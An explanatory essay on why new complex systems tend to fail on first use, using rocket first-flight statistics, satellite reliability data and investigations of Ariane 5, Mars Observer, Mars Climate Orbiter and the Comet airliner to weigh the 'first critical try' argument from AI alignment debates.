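# Why complex systems fail on first use, and whether irreversible failure undermines learning by trial and error

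## The question and the terms it needs

Ariane 5 was a European heavy-lift rocket that flew from French Guiana between 1996 and 2023. Its first flight, on 4 June 1996, lasted 37 seconds. According to the European Space Agency's history of the Cluster mission, aerodynamic loads broke the rocket apart, its automatic destruct system fired, and debris from the four Cluster research satellites on board fell across the mangrove swamps near the launch site. The second flight, in October 1997, partly failed, and the third, a year later, fully succeeded. In 2021 an Ariane 5 launched the James Webb Space Telescope so accurately that the telescope saved propellant and gained working life, according to SpaceNews's report on the rocket's 117th and last flight in July 2023. Of the 116 flights before the last one, 111 succeeded, according to *Ariane 5, the legendary launcher, takes to the skies*, by the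 French space agency CNES.

Suppose instead that the loss in 1996 had ended all further attempts. Ariane 5's record would be a single failed flight. Investigators might still have worked out what went wrong, but they could not have applied what they learned to a second rocket. The engineers would have been just as able and the design no worse, but they would have lacked the later flights on which the rocket became reliable.

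Engineers make most machines dependable by building them, using them and fixing what breaks. How far that method holds up when a single failure could be final is an old worry about dangerous technologies, and it has become a point of dispute about advanced AI. The reasoning behind the worry has three steps:

1. First versions of complex systems tend to fail.
2. Their reliability improves through experience, as people find the faults and fix them.
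3. That improvement needs a learner who survives each failure and a trial that someone can repeat.

If all three hold, a mature technology's good record is a poor guide to how well a new one will work when nobody can try again after a failure. In an invented example, a new design fails on half of first attempts, a quarter of second attempts and an eighth of third attempts, because each failure exposes faults that the team then removes. A team that can try up to three times has a 1 in 64 chance of failing every time, so its chance of succeeding is better than 98%. If the first failure is final, the chance of success is 50%.

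*First deployment* is the first use of a new design under real operating conditions, as opposed to a simulation or a test of its parts. *Iterative improvement* is the cycle of building, using, observing what fails, fixing it and trying again. *Reliability growth* is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and remove its faults. A design can be more or less new. ESA's *Ariane 5 bows out in style* (2023) describes Ariane 1 to 4 as closely related rockets and Ariane 5 as essentially an all-new launch system. Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, was therefore a first deployment in a fuller sense than Ariane 4's first flight.

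### The bathtub curve, and what it leaves out

The standard picture of failures over time comes from goods that factories make in large numbers. Engineers follow a batch of identical units and work out the failure rate at each age, counting only the units that have survived so far. If F(t) is the fraction of the batch that has failed by age t, and f(t) is the speed at which that fraction is growing, the failure rate is

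h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

In practice, engineers estimate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the total hours of use. If 1,000 units enter their thirteenth month and 5 fail during its 720 hours, the rate for that month is 5 / (1,000 × 720), or about 7 failures per million hours of use.

The failure rate usually follows a bathtub-shaped curve as a product ages. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that this shape appears regularly across many kinds of mechanical and electronic equipment. The rate starts high and falls quickly, typically over several weeks to a few months. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's useful life and climbs again as materials wear out.

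The falling left-hand side of the curve often reflects weak units dropping out rather than learning. If 2% of the units in a batch contain a bad part and fail after 100 hours on average, while the other 98% last 100,000 hours on average, the batch starts with a failure rate of about 210 per million hours. After 500 hours the rate is down to about 11 because nearly all the weak units have failed, even though nobody has examined a broken unit or changed anything. Suhir (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop*, ties the curve to mass-fabricated products because a statistical process lowers the rate early on and a separate physical process, ageing, raises it at the end.

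Unlike a bad part, a design fault is present in every unit. Waiting for weak units to fail therefore doesn't lower the failure rate, and a replacement from the same production line will fail under the same conditions. The rate falls only when somebody finds the fault and changes the design. A manufacturer can catch bad parts by running each unit for a while before shipping it, but this exposes a design fault only if the run reproduces the conditions that trigger it.

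The bathtub curve and the reliability growth curve can both slope downwards, but the first plots failure rate against the age of a unit and the second against accumulated experience with a design. An expendable rocket flies only once, so any improvement between the first Ariane 5 and the hundredth can't have come from an individual rocket becoming more reliable with age. For systems that people repair and keep using, NIST uses another measure, the average number of failures per unit of time across successive repairs. It notes that a repair may leave the system as good as new, better or worse, and learning can play a part when the repair leaves it better.

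### Judging risk without a record

Before a system is first deployed, it has no operating record, so engineers estimate its risk. In the main method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate the chance of each and add up the chances. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its glossary entry *Probabilistic risk analysis* (2007), describes the method as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

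If a risk assessment is wrong about what can go wrong, the rest of it will be unreliable. An *underappreciated risk* is a hazard that the assessment left out or rated far too low. One kind that matters especially for systems with backups is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or condition disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Suppose either of two pumps can do a job, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million demands. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flood disables both, the true failure rate is about a hundred times higher than the calculated one, and better pumps would hardly reduce it. A design fault in two identical backups could also disable both. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that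 such failures occur in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy, and that specialists have no standard definition for them.

Experience corrects estimates of this kind, sometimes without an accident. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an accident but did not, such as a flood that stops a few centimetres below the pumps.

### Three scales of irreversibility

A *recoverable failure* is one after which the people responsible can learn from it and try again, even if the unit that failed is lost. An *irreversible failure* is one whose main harm nobody can undo. Such harms vary widely, and in the extreme case the failure also leaves nobody able to try again. A failure can be both recoverable and irreversible, because the first term depends on whether people can learn and try again, and the second on whether the harm can be undone.

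The smallest kind of irreversible failure is the loss of a single unit. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it on 21 August 1993, a few days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, as Nautilus' *This Mars Probe Went Missing* (2025) recounts. The probe could not be recovered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, puts its cost at $813 million in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He regards the mission as a single shot for the managers and scientists who had staked years of their careers on it, but not for humanity.

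Even at this scale, whether a loss can be replaced depends on money and spare parts as much as on physics. The people behind Cluster thought in June 1996 that ten years of work had been wasted. But ESA had flight spares and a design that had already been developed and tested. In April 1997 it approved a recovery mission at 214 million ECU (the euro's predecessor), and two Soyuz rockets carried four new satellites into orbit in the summer of 2000. They did science until September 2024, according to the Royal Belgian Institute for Space Aeronomy's *Cluster's final dance*. The builders could not make an exact copy of the first mission because some parts were no longer on the market and some of the staff had retired, as the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research's *The Aborted Launch of Cluster I* explains. A trial that people can repeat in principle may therefore become harder to repeat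 each year.

The next scale is lasting harm to a region. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded during a test on 26 April 1986, displacing some 335,000 people, according to Power Magazine. Accounts differ on how much land is still empty. *Strikes on nuclear facilities and other hazardous sites has now become reality* (Arhirova, 2026) gives 2,600 square kilometres for the exclusion zone, while *Chernobyl, 40 years since disaster*, an AFP report in Oman Observer, counts more than 2,200 in Ukraine and a further 2,600 in Belarus. The harm is irreversible and will outlast everyone who was there, but the learner survived, so Chernobyl is recoverable in the sense that matters for learning. The plant's last working reactor ran until 2000, and World Nuclear News' *Potential sites identified for SMRs in Chernobyl exclusion zone* reports proposals to put small new reactors inside the zone.

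At the largest scale, failure can leave no one to learn from it. Human extinction is the clear case, and by its nature has no precedent. The wider term *existential catastrophe* covers both human extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the second case, survivors might understand what had gone wrong but have no power to act on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that humanity cannot approach risks of this kind by trial and error. Yudkowsky compares them to gambler's ruin in mathematics, where a bettor who has lost all their money cannot bet again, however good the odds.

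### First deployment and first critical try

The *first critical try* is the first attempt at which failure would be irreversible, even if safer attempts came before it. The phrase comes from the debate over AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems acceptable aims. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) carefully analyzes the concept. A first critical try can easily be confused with a first deployment.

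A system's first deployment can come long before its first critical use. Ariane 5 first launched in 1996, and its critical launch came 25 years later, when it carried the Webb telescope, which had no replacement. By then, the rocket's early faults had already shown up in launches that destroyed other satellites. *Staged deployment* tries to create this order deliberately, by moving to full use in steps small enough that people can survive and study a failure at each one. The two events coincide when no small version exists, or when the small version is too unlike the full one for people to learn much from it.

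Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, adds that the people involved may not know when a critical try is under way, and that others can follow even if it succeeds. The Viking 1 lander is an example from a single mission. It had launched and landed successfully and had worked on Mars for six years when, in Yudkowsky's account, controllers sent it a software update in November 1982 to help an ageing battery. The update overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and contact never resumed. An update of that sort does not look like a critical try, but this one was critical because it left the lander unable to receive corrections.

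Carlsmith also points out a limit to the three-step argument. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try with respect to the assumption that it is not poisoned, and will not learn from being wrong. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. Irreversible failure is a reason for alarm only when it is also reasonably likely, so the argument depends on the claim that first versions tend to fail.

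### What would count as evidence

That claim gains support if early uses of new designs fail more often than later uses of the same designs, across different makers, countries and decades, in records that include little-known cases as well as famous ones. It loses support if the excess disappears after accounting for bad parts and inexperienced builders, since those factors, rather than novelty, would then explain it. Test flights in which engineers expected to lose the vehicle need separate treatment.

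Whether experience causes the improvement is harder to establish. Learning would make the failure rate fall, but so would a market in which customers abandon the worst designs and only the good ones reach a hundredth flight. The persuasive evidence is a specific fault that was fixed and did not recur. If the rate fell just as fast in programmes that never investigate their failures, that would count heavily against the claim that experience causes the improvement. Estimates of the failure rate made before first deployment are also relevant. If they match the later record, experience had little to correct, but if they are much too low, the size of the gap indicates how much only use could reveal.

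Learning by trial and error requires a survivor and a repeatable trial, partly by definition. The open question is how much of the learning has to come from failures of the whole system in real use. Such failures may be hard to replace because the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures engineers have seen. In NIST's example, 5 failures among 10 units give engineers more information than 2 failures among 1,000. But engineers can also cause failures on purpose, by running parts far beyond their normal load, and can learn from near misses or from similar systems where less is at stake. The claim would be weaker if projects with no chance of a second attempt had worked the first time, particularly if their builders had little earlier experience to draw on. It would be stronger if systems had passed every test anyone could devise and then failed in service for a reason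 none of the tests could have reproduced.

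## Failure rates of new rockets and satellites

Rocket launches provide the best record for checking whether new designs fail more often than mature ones, because each launch is a separate trial with a recorded date and outcome, and dozens of organisations in many countries have built a rocket from scratch. *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, by the space-data company Slingshot Aerospace, uses the company's Seradata launch database to report failures among new rockets that first flew between 2010 and March 2025. Failures occurred in 18 of 40 first flights (45%), 7 of 26 second flights (27%), 1 of 18 third flights (6%), 2 of 13 fourth flights (15%) and none of 12 fifth flights.

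### First flights since Sputnik

Counts for other periods give failure rates close to 45%. After SpaceX lost its first Falcon 1 in March 2006, *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) examined the common belief that most new rockets fail. It reviewed the first orbital attempt of every rocket family since Sputnik and found that slightly more than half had succeeded. The Space Review's *First flight facts* argued that 1950s builders knew too little for their record to be a fair guide to modern rockets. It counted only first flights since 1980, excluding rockets derived directly from an existing one, and found that the failure rate was no lower.

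| Count | Period of first flights | First flights that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1957–2006 | 21 of 48 (44%), plus 2 partial successes |
| The Space Review | 1980–2002 | 14 of 29 (48%) |
| Seradata | 1990–2013 | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| Slingshot Aerospace | 2010–2025 | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The periods overlap, so some rockets appear in more than one row. Even so, there is little sign that decades of engineering knowledge have made first flights safer. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013), the source of the third row, suggested that first flights were getting safer, because only 3 of the 10 brand-new rockets since 2000 had failed on their first flight, but the later failure rate of 45% does not support this.

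The German company Isar Aerospace lost its first Spectrum rocket in March 2025 after about 30 seconds of flight, and the Australian company Gilmour Space lost its first Eris that July. Seradata's *Gilmour Space's Eris rocket succumbs to the curse of maiden flights* repeats the 45% figure. New Glenn, a much larger American rocket, succeeded on its first flight in January 2025. Early in 2026, the Chinese Ceres-2 failed on its first flight, less than 12 hours after the failure of a Long March 3B, one of China's most-flown rockets. The Long March failure ended a run of 50 successes, according to *Rocket Report*.

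These rates depend on what counts as a failure. Isar's chief executive called the Spectrum flight, whose upper stage carried instruments rather than a customer's satellite, "a great success". The Space Review counts it as a mission failure, along with flights that deliver a working satellite to a slightly wrong orbit. On that broad definition, about 6% of the roughly 2,500 launches between 1980 and 2006 failed, and about half of those failed launches never reached any orbit. New rockets therefore failed on their first flights about eight times as often as rockets in general.

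### Inexperienced builders and modified designs

NASA's estimate of the failure rate for new rockets is much lower, at about 1 in 10, with a confidence range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of US rockets between 1980 and 2017.

Much of the gap between 10% and 45% comes from which rockets were counted. The list behind the 10% figure leaves out any developer with fewer than five successful launches. It also counts a modified version of an existing rocket as new if the change was significant, such as a different engine, upper stage or arrangement of strap-on boosters. It has nine versions of the Delta 4 and nine of the Atlas 5, whereas Seradata's 2013 table has a single row for the Delta 4. Most parts of a modified rocket have flown before,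 and its team has launched rockets before.

Older figures give a rough idea of how much each choice affects the failure rate. The *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005), published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator that also licenses commercial launches, reports that between 1980 and 2002 launch operators with no previous success failed in 8 of 11 attempts with new rockets, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. The Space Review gives 73% for novices and 33% for experienced companies for the same period. Excluding novices therefore lowers the first-flight failure rate from nearly half to around 30%. The remaining fall, from 30% to 10%, is probably mostly due to counting modified rockets as new, although NASA's data also cover more years and only one country. Including second flights explains little, because experienced companies failed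 on 38% of those, which is no better than their record on first flights.

Inexperience explains only part of the high failure rate of first flights. Builders who already had a working rocket still failed on about 30% of the first flights of truly new ones, around five times the general failure rate.

Failure rates also vary among new operators. A worked example in the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft guidance document, lists 19 failures in 67 first and second flights by new operators with new vehicles. The FAA sorts these flights into three groups, according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. The highest-risk group had 10 failures in 14 flights, and the other two had 4 in 27 and 5 in 26.

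To decide whether such differences are meaningful, the FAA represents each group's unknown failure probability by a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. With r failures and s successes, its parameters are r + 0.5 and s + 0.5, and its average is (r + 0.5)/(r + s + 1). The averages here are 70%, 16% and 20%. The FAA treats the highest-risk group as distinct because its curve barely overlaps the other two, but it sees no good reason to separate those two because their curves overlap so much.

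### Following the same rockets over time

A fall in failure rates like the one in Seradata's table, from 45% on first flights to zero on fifth flights, can occur without any learning if companies give up after a failure. Suppose that companies build 100 new rockets and never improve them. Fifty are bad designs that fail 80% of the time, and 50 are good designs that fail 10% of the time. On average, 45 first flights fail. If every company with a failure gives up, 10 bad designs and 45 good ones remain, and the failure rate is 23% on second flights and 13% on third flights.

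Companies sometimes abandon a rocket after a failure. Relativity Space raised over $1.3 billion and spent seven or eight years developing Terran 1, then cancelled it after a partial failure in 2023, according to Kulu's (2025) survey of small launchers. An article in The Space Review found that novice firms' failure rate dropped to 33% on third launches, and attributed the drop as much to firms disappearing after a second loss as to learning. In Seradata's table since 2010, 4 of the 7 rockets that failed on their second flight have no recorded third flight, compared with 4 of the 19 that succeeded. A missing third flight does not always mean the rocket was abandoned. Some of the rockets were too new to have flown again, and China's Long March 5 has flown many times since the failure that ends its row in the table.

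The later columns also contain fewer flights. A single failure among the 12 fifth flights would have changed the rate from 0 to 8%.

Following the same rockets from their first flight to their fifth removes the effect of drop-outs. Seradata's two tables each include twelve rockets that had flown at least five times, and no rocket is in both groups.

| Flight | Failures among 12 rockets, 1990–2013 table | Failures among 12 rockets, 2010–2025 table | Both groups |
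|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4 | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 1 of 24 (4%) |

The failure rate still falls among these 24 rockets, from 42% on first flights to about 10% on the next four flights combined, a gap too wide for chance to explain easily. If anything, the comparison understates the difference because it leaves out designs that never recovered from an early loss. Most of the improvement comes right after the first flight, and the sample is too small to show a reliable trend from the second flight to the fifth. The Space Review's longer count suggests that improvement continues slowly, since new rockets' failure rate stayed at least twice the general average through their first eight launches.

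In the table since 2010, 5 of the 13 rockets that flew again after a failed first flight also failed on their second, compared with 2 of the 13 that flew again after a successful first flight. With groups this small the difference could be luck, but it is what one would expect if some designs or teams were weaker than others and a single failure exposed only some of their faults. According to Seradata's *reliability info*, Firefly's Alpha rocket failed on its first, second and fourth flights, succeeded on its fifth, and failed again on its sixth in April 2025.

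Tracking the same designs over time shows that they improved with use, but it does not show why. Engineers may have removed particular faults, or launch crews may have become more practised at preparing the same rocket.

### Why the whole industry improves so slowly

In *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures*, Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) put the failure rate of orbital launches above 5% and found no significant improvement in fifty years. One might have expected the industry's failure rate to drop steadily if each design improves.

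NASA's records for the United States look similar. Go, Lawrence and colleagues (*Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective*, 2017) examined all 795 US orbital flights from 1980 to 2015, including those from the multinational Sea Launch platform. They found that on 52 flights, an error in the rocket damaged the payload or prevented its correct delivery. They attributed 48% of these errors to processes such as manufacturing, assembly and quality checks, and 35% to design. Both kinds occurred at a roughly constant rate over the 36 years.

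Go and colleagues do not take this as evidence against reliability growth, because manufacturers kept introducing new rockets and changing the parts and flight profiles of old ones. The pooled record therefore mixes dissimilar systems at different stages of maturity, and they conclude that looking for growth requires studying particular vehicles separately. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), a US non-profit that advises the government on space programmes, sorts its data by vehicle family. It forecasts the success of national security launches from the history of more than 800 US and European missions, and finds that experience with a family is one of the most important influences on reliability. Its forecasts become less certain at high flight numbers because few families get that far, and only one family of small rockets had flown more than 20 times.

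The worldwide failure rate can also fall when a mature rocket makes a larger share of launches, even if first flights remain as risky as before. According to Seradata's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses*, 8 of 259 orbital attempts failed in 2024, or about 3%. According to *Rocket Report*, 321 of 329 attempts in 2025 reached orbit or came close, and SpaceX's Falcon 9 made 165 flights, about half the total.

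### What a run of successes proves

Cross and Vesely also estimated how the failure probability of a new rocket changes as it flies. They imagined a two-stage rocket with three liquid engines and two solid motors on the first stage and two liquid engines on the upper stage. For each part or operation, they divided the failures on past first and second flights by the number of times it had flown. Upper-stage liquid engines, for example, had failed 3 times in 148, or about 2% of the time, so two of them contribute about 4%. If p₁ to p₇ are the failure probabilities of the seven groups of parts and operations, the chance that at least one fails is

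P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₇).

For the imagined rocket this gives 0.134. The estimate falls to 0.070 after one flight, 0.024 after five and 0.013 after ten.

These later figures apply only to a rocket that has had no failures so far. A tenfold fall over ten flights sounds like rapid reliability growth, but the estimates would fall in much the same way if the rocket never changed. After n successful flights, they all lie within about 0.001 of

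p(n) = 0.147 / (n + 1.09).

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a formula of this form when a rocket's chance of failure is fixed but unknown. Each success makes it more likely that the rocket was reliable from the start. By the same rule, a rocket that failed on its first flight and flew again unchanged would have a failure probability of about 0.55 on its second. Cross and Vesely plotted flight outcomes in order, which gives better evidence of actual improvement. Failures became rarer over roughly the first ten flights and then occurred more or less at random.

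A rocket's failure rate is also quite uncertain after ten successes in a row. The FAA's 2005 guide puts the chance of failure on the eleventh flight at 7%, more than five times Cross and Vesely's figure for the same record. The FAA uses only the rocket's own flights. It takes the midpoint between zero and the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 80% confidence, which is about 15%. Cross and Vesely start from the record of experienced US developers, which is much better than average. Ten flights are too few to show which starting point suits a particular rocket.

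### Early failures of satellites

A rocket finishes its work within hours, but a satellite has to keep working for months or years, so researchers can plot satellite failures against age. Castet and Saleh (2009), in *Satellite and satellite subsystems reliability*, used data on 1,584 Earth-orbiting satellites launched between January 1990 and October 2008. Many satellites are still working when such a study ends, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Researchers handle this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Each time a satellite fails, they multiply the estimated share of survivors by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number still working and under observation just before the failure. When a satellite is retired in working order, they remove it from n without counting it as a failure.

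Early failure is most obvious among CubeSats, small satellites in a standard cube-based format that many universities build. *Reliability of CubeSats* (Langer and Bouwmeester, 2016) covers 178 that had reached orbit by June 2014, excluding launch failures. About 18% were dead on arrival, meaning they left the rocket safely but never showed a detectable sign of working. Only about two-thirds were still working after 100 days (95% confidence interval 59% to 73%), and a little over half after two years (48% to 65%). Even excluding those that never worked, more failed in the first 100 days than in the following 21 months.

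To describe the decline, Langer and Bouwmeester fitted a curve of the form

R(t) = 0.815 × exp(−(t/4,662)^0.48),

where R(t) is the share still working after t days and 0.815 is the share that worked at the start. An exponent below 1 means that the failure rate falls with age. On this curve, a CubeSat that has survived ten days is failing at about eleven times the rate of one that has survived a thousand. A more elaborate curve fitted the data better, but the early concentration of failures is already visible in the raw counts.

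This is the early, falling part of the bathtub curve rather than reliability growth. CubeSats are still relevant to first deployment because many are one-off designs by inexperienced teams, so an early loss may be as likely to come from a design fault as from a bad part. Langer and Bouwmeester note that many early failures reflect too little testing of the complete satellite under flight-like conditions, which suggests that builders could have caught some of them on the ground.

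Failed satellites can also be hard to learn from. A CubeSat that never makes contact sends back no data about what went wrong, and developers had no likely explanation for about half of these cases. The Space Review reported that a third of all CubeSat failures in the database have no known cause. Even if a team survives a failure, it can't use it to improve the next design if the failure leaves no evidence.

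The teams were also more optimistic about their own satellites than about other people's. In Langer and Bouwmeester's survey, developers estimated on average a 49% chance that a university CubeSat would fail within six months. They gave their own satellites a 17% chance of failing at any point in the planned mission, which would often last longer than six months.

*Statistical Reliability Estimation of Satellites Operating from 1991-2020* (2023) grouped satellites by launch date and found a general improvement in reliability over thirty years. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles*, which covers missions between 1958 and 2022, found that early failure also affects deep-space missions as a whole.

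### Limits of the launch record as a guide to other technologies

The 45% figure can't be assumed to apply to other technologies, because rockets work with very small margins. As Day points out, an aeroplane can glide after an engine fails and sometimes survives structural damage, while the same faults usually destroy a rocket. A design with wider margins could contain as many faults but lose far fewer units to them. Todd and colleagues contrast the launch failure rate of more than 1 in 20 with a fatal accident rate in commercial aviation on the order of 1 in 10 million. The two rates measure different things, since many launch failures would not have killed anyone, but the gap is still very large.

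The first-flight failure rate also depends partly on how much risk developers choose to take. A company that can afford to lose a rocket may fly early to find its faults, and the FAA observes that developers who follow this "fail fast" approach generally fail more often on initial flights than those who try to remove weaknesses beforehand. The same engineers might test for longer if a loss would end the programme. The 45% rate comes mostly from builders who expected to try again, so it probably overstates the risk for a project prepared throughout for a single attempt. Launch counts alone are not enough to determine how much difference such preparation makes.

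In other respects, rockets may give too favourable a picture. Their failures are usually quick and obvious. Where a fault takes years to cause harm, or operators cannot easily tell success from failure, a good first performance is weaker evidence of safety, and the people in charge see fewer faults they could correct. Rockets also do much the same job on each flight, so lessons from early flights apply well to later ones. Such lessons are less useful when each new version of a system is much more powerful than the last or faces different conditions.

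Launch records can support the claims that first versions tend to fail and that surviving designs improve. But no failure in these tables prevented everyone from trying again, even when it put a company out of business.

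## What investigators found when first versions failed

Failure counts show how often new designs fail, but little about why. Official investigations explain more, because a panel with access to the documents, the wreckage and the engineers can often trace a loss to a decision that had looked sensible years earlier.

### Ariane 5

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure of Ariane 5's first flight to the rocket's two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's rotation and movement and send the results to the main computer. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software. Engineers had taken the design almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well.

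Part of the software aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the launch pad. Its results were useless after lift-off, but on earlier Arianes it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode. That way, if controllers halted a countdown in its last seconds, they could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

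The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The designers had identified seven variables that might become too large for such a conversion, but they protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three had either a physical limit or a large safety margin. On Ariane 4 the horizontal velocity stayed within range. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the unit's specification.

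About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the number went over the limit in the backup unit. The unit reported the fault and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The main computer processed the active unit's fault report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles all the way to one side to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and broke up.

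The shutdown rule made sense for a random hardware fault, since the backup would normally still work. But both units had the same design error, so the rule switched off two units whose hardware was working.

Nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. A test bench cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals. The board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. Simulations of the whole flight used a software substitute for the units. The team had planned to include the real ones but changed its mind in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified. After the loss, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. Searchers also recovered both units from the swamp with the error still in their memory.

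### Mars Observer

Investigators never proved what destroyed Mars Observer. NASA had planned the probe as a slightly modified version of a production-line satellite built for Earth orbit. According to NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), engineers changed many of its systems so much that those systems' earlier record no longer applied. Other systems stayed the same, but nobody checked that they would work on a three-year mission to another planet.

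The board concluded that the most probable cause was in the propulsion system. The main engines burned a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact. Helium from a shared tank pressurised both through connected pipes, and one-way valves were supposed to stop the oxidiser from creeping back up its pipe. The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. Managers postponed this until just before arrival because, on the Viking spacecraft, leaking propellants could form salts that made the pressure regulator leak. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) dates the decision to February 1992. The delay reduced a known risk, but it meant the valves had to hold back the oxidiser for eleven months in the cold.

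After the loss, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, tested identical valves. The results implied that one or two grams of oxidiser could have leaked past them during the journey, even if neither valve was faulty. When the helium began to flow, it could have swept this oxidiser into the fuel pipe. Burning less than a tenth of a gram would release enough heat to melt a centimetre of the thin titanium tubing. A burst pipe would have vented helium and set the probe spinning, probably at 30 to 50 degrees per second, too fast for it to communicate or keep its batteries charged. An unnamed engineer told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that "there was no problem with the check valves", because they had not been meant to work that way.

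Experiments only partly supported this explanation. When an Air Force laboratory mixed the two propellants in similar pipes, most runs produced no pressure surge, but one with four grams of oxidiser reached about 300 times atmospheric pressure.

The board had no data from the failure itself. Controllers had programmed the transmitter to switch off for 14 minutes during the pressurisation because they feared that the shock from explosive valves would damage its amplifier tubes. Nobody had tested whether the tubes could withstand the shock. Without data, the board considered 59 possible failures and eliminated most of them. It ruled out random faults because a fault equally likely at any moment of the journey would have had only about a 1 in 35,000 chance of striking during the planned gap. Three potential causes remained besides the leaking oxidiser. In its final days the board also learned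 that the launch rocket's first stage had run out of fuel and might have jolted the probe, but it had no time to investigate.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

Lockheed Martin built Mars Climate Orbiter and operated it from Denver, while a team at JPL in California navigated it. The orbiter had a solar panel on only one side, so the pressure of sunlight tended to turn it slowly. Flywheels countered this by spinning faster, and small thrusters fired from time to time so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also changed the orbiter's path slightly.

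NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that Lockheed Martin's ground software gave the strength of these thruster firings in pound-seconds. The written specification called for newton-seconds, and JPL's software read the figures as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

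The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter around daily so that the twisting would cancel out, but they dropped the plan as unnecessary and did not tell the navigators. The navigators seem to have assumed that the orbiter was much like the earlier Mars Global Surveyor, whose panels were symmetrical. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, the expected number would have brought the orbiter in about 12 to 17 kilometres too low, instead of the actual 170 or so.

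For the first four months, errors in the data files kept the navigators from using them. They began using corrected files in April 1999 and within a week saw signs that something was wrong. But they could directly measure only the orbiter's motion towards or away from Earth, and the thruster firings pushed it mostly sideways. They raised the problem by email instead of through the formal reporting system. Meanwhile, the orbiter was calculating its firings correctly and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch.

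The last planned course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the following week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre but had not prepared one. The orbiter could survive at altitudes down to about 80 kilometres, but later calculations put its closest approach at 57.

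SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* includes NASA's statement that the real problem was the lack of checks to catch the mistake. The board worked quickly so that its advice could help Mars Polar Lander, which was already on its way. NASA lost contact with the lander as it arrived on 3 December 1999. Reviewers later suspected that false signals from its landing legs had shut down the engines too early, a fault unrelated to units or navigation.

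### The de Havilland Comet

In 1952, the British-built Comet became the first jet airliner in passenger service. According to the consultancy ThinkReliability, it was designed for twice the speed, altitude and cabin pressure of other airliners. On each flight, the cabin stretched as the plane climbed and relaxed as it came down. Repeated stretching can cause fatigue, in which cracks grow in metal at loads far below those that would break it at once.

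On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers modified the parts they suspected. They did not consider fuselage fatigue, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Flights resumed on 23 March, and just over two weeks later a second Comet crashed near Naples after 900 pressurised flights.

Investigators then put a complete Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized its cabin until it burst. The wreckage from Elba showed that the cabin had failed first, and in the same basic way as the one in the tank, according to the reasoning quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954*. The evidence for the second crash was weaker. Hansard (1955), the record of the UK Parliament, reports that the minister told MPs that nobody could salvage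 the Naples wreckage and that the court of inquiry could give no definite answer on the cause of the crash.

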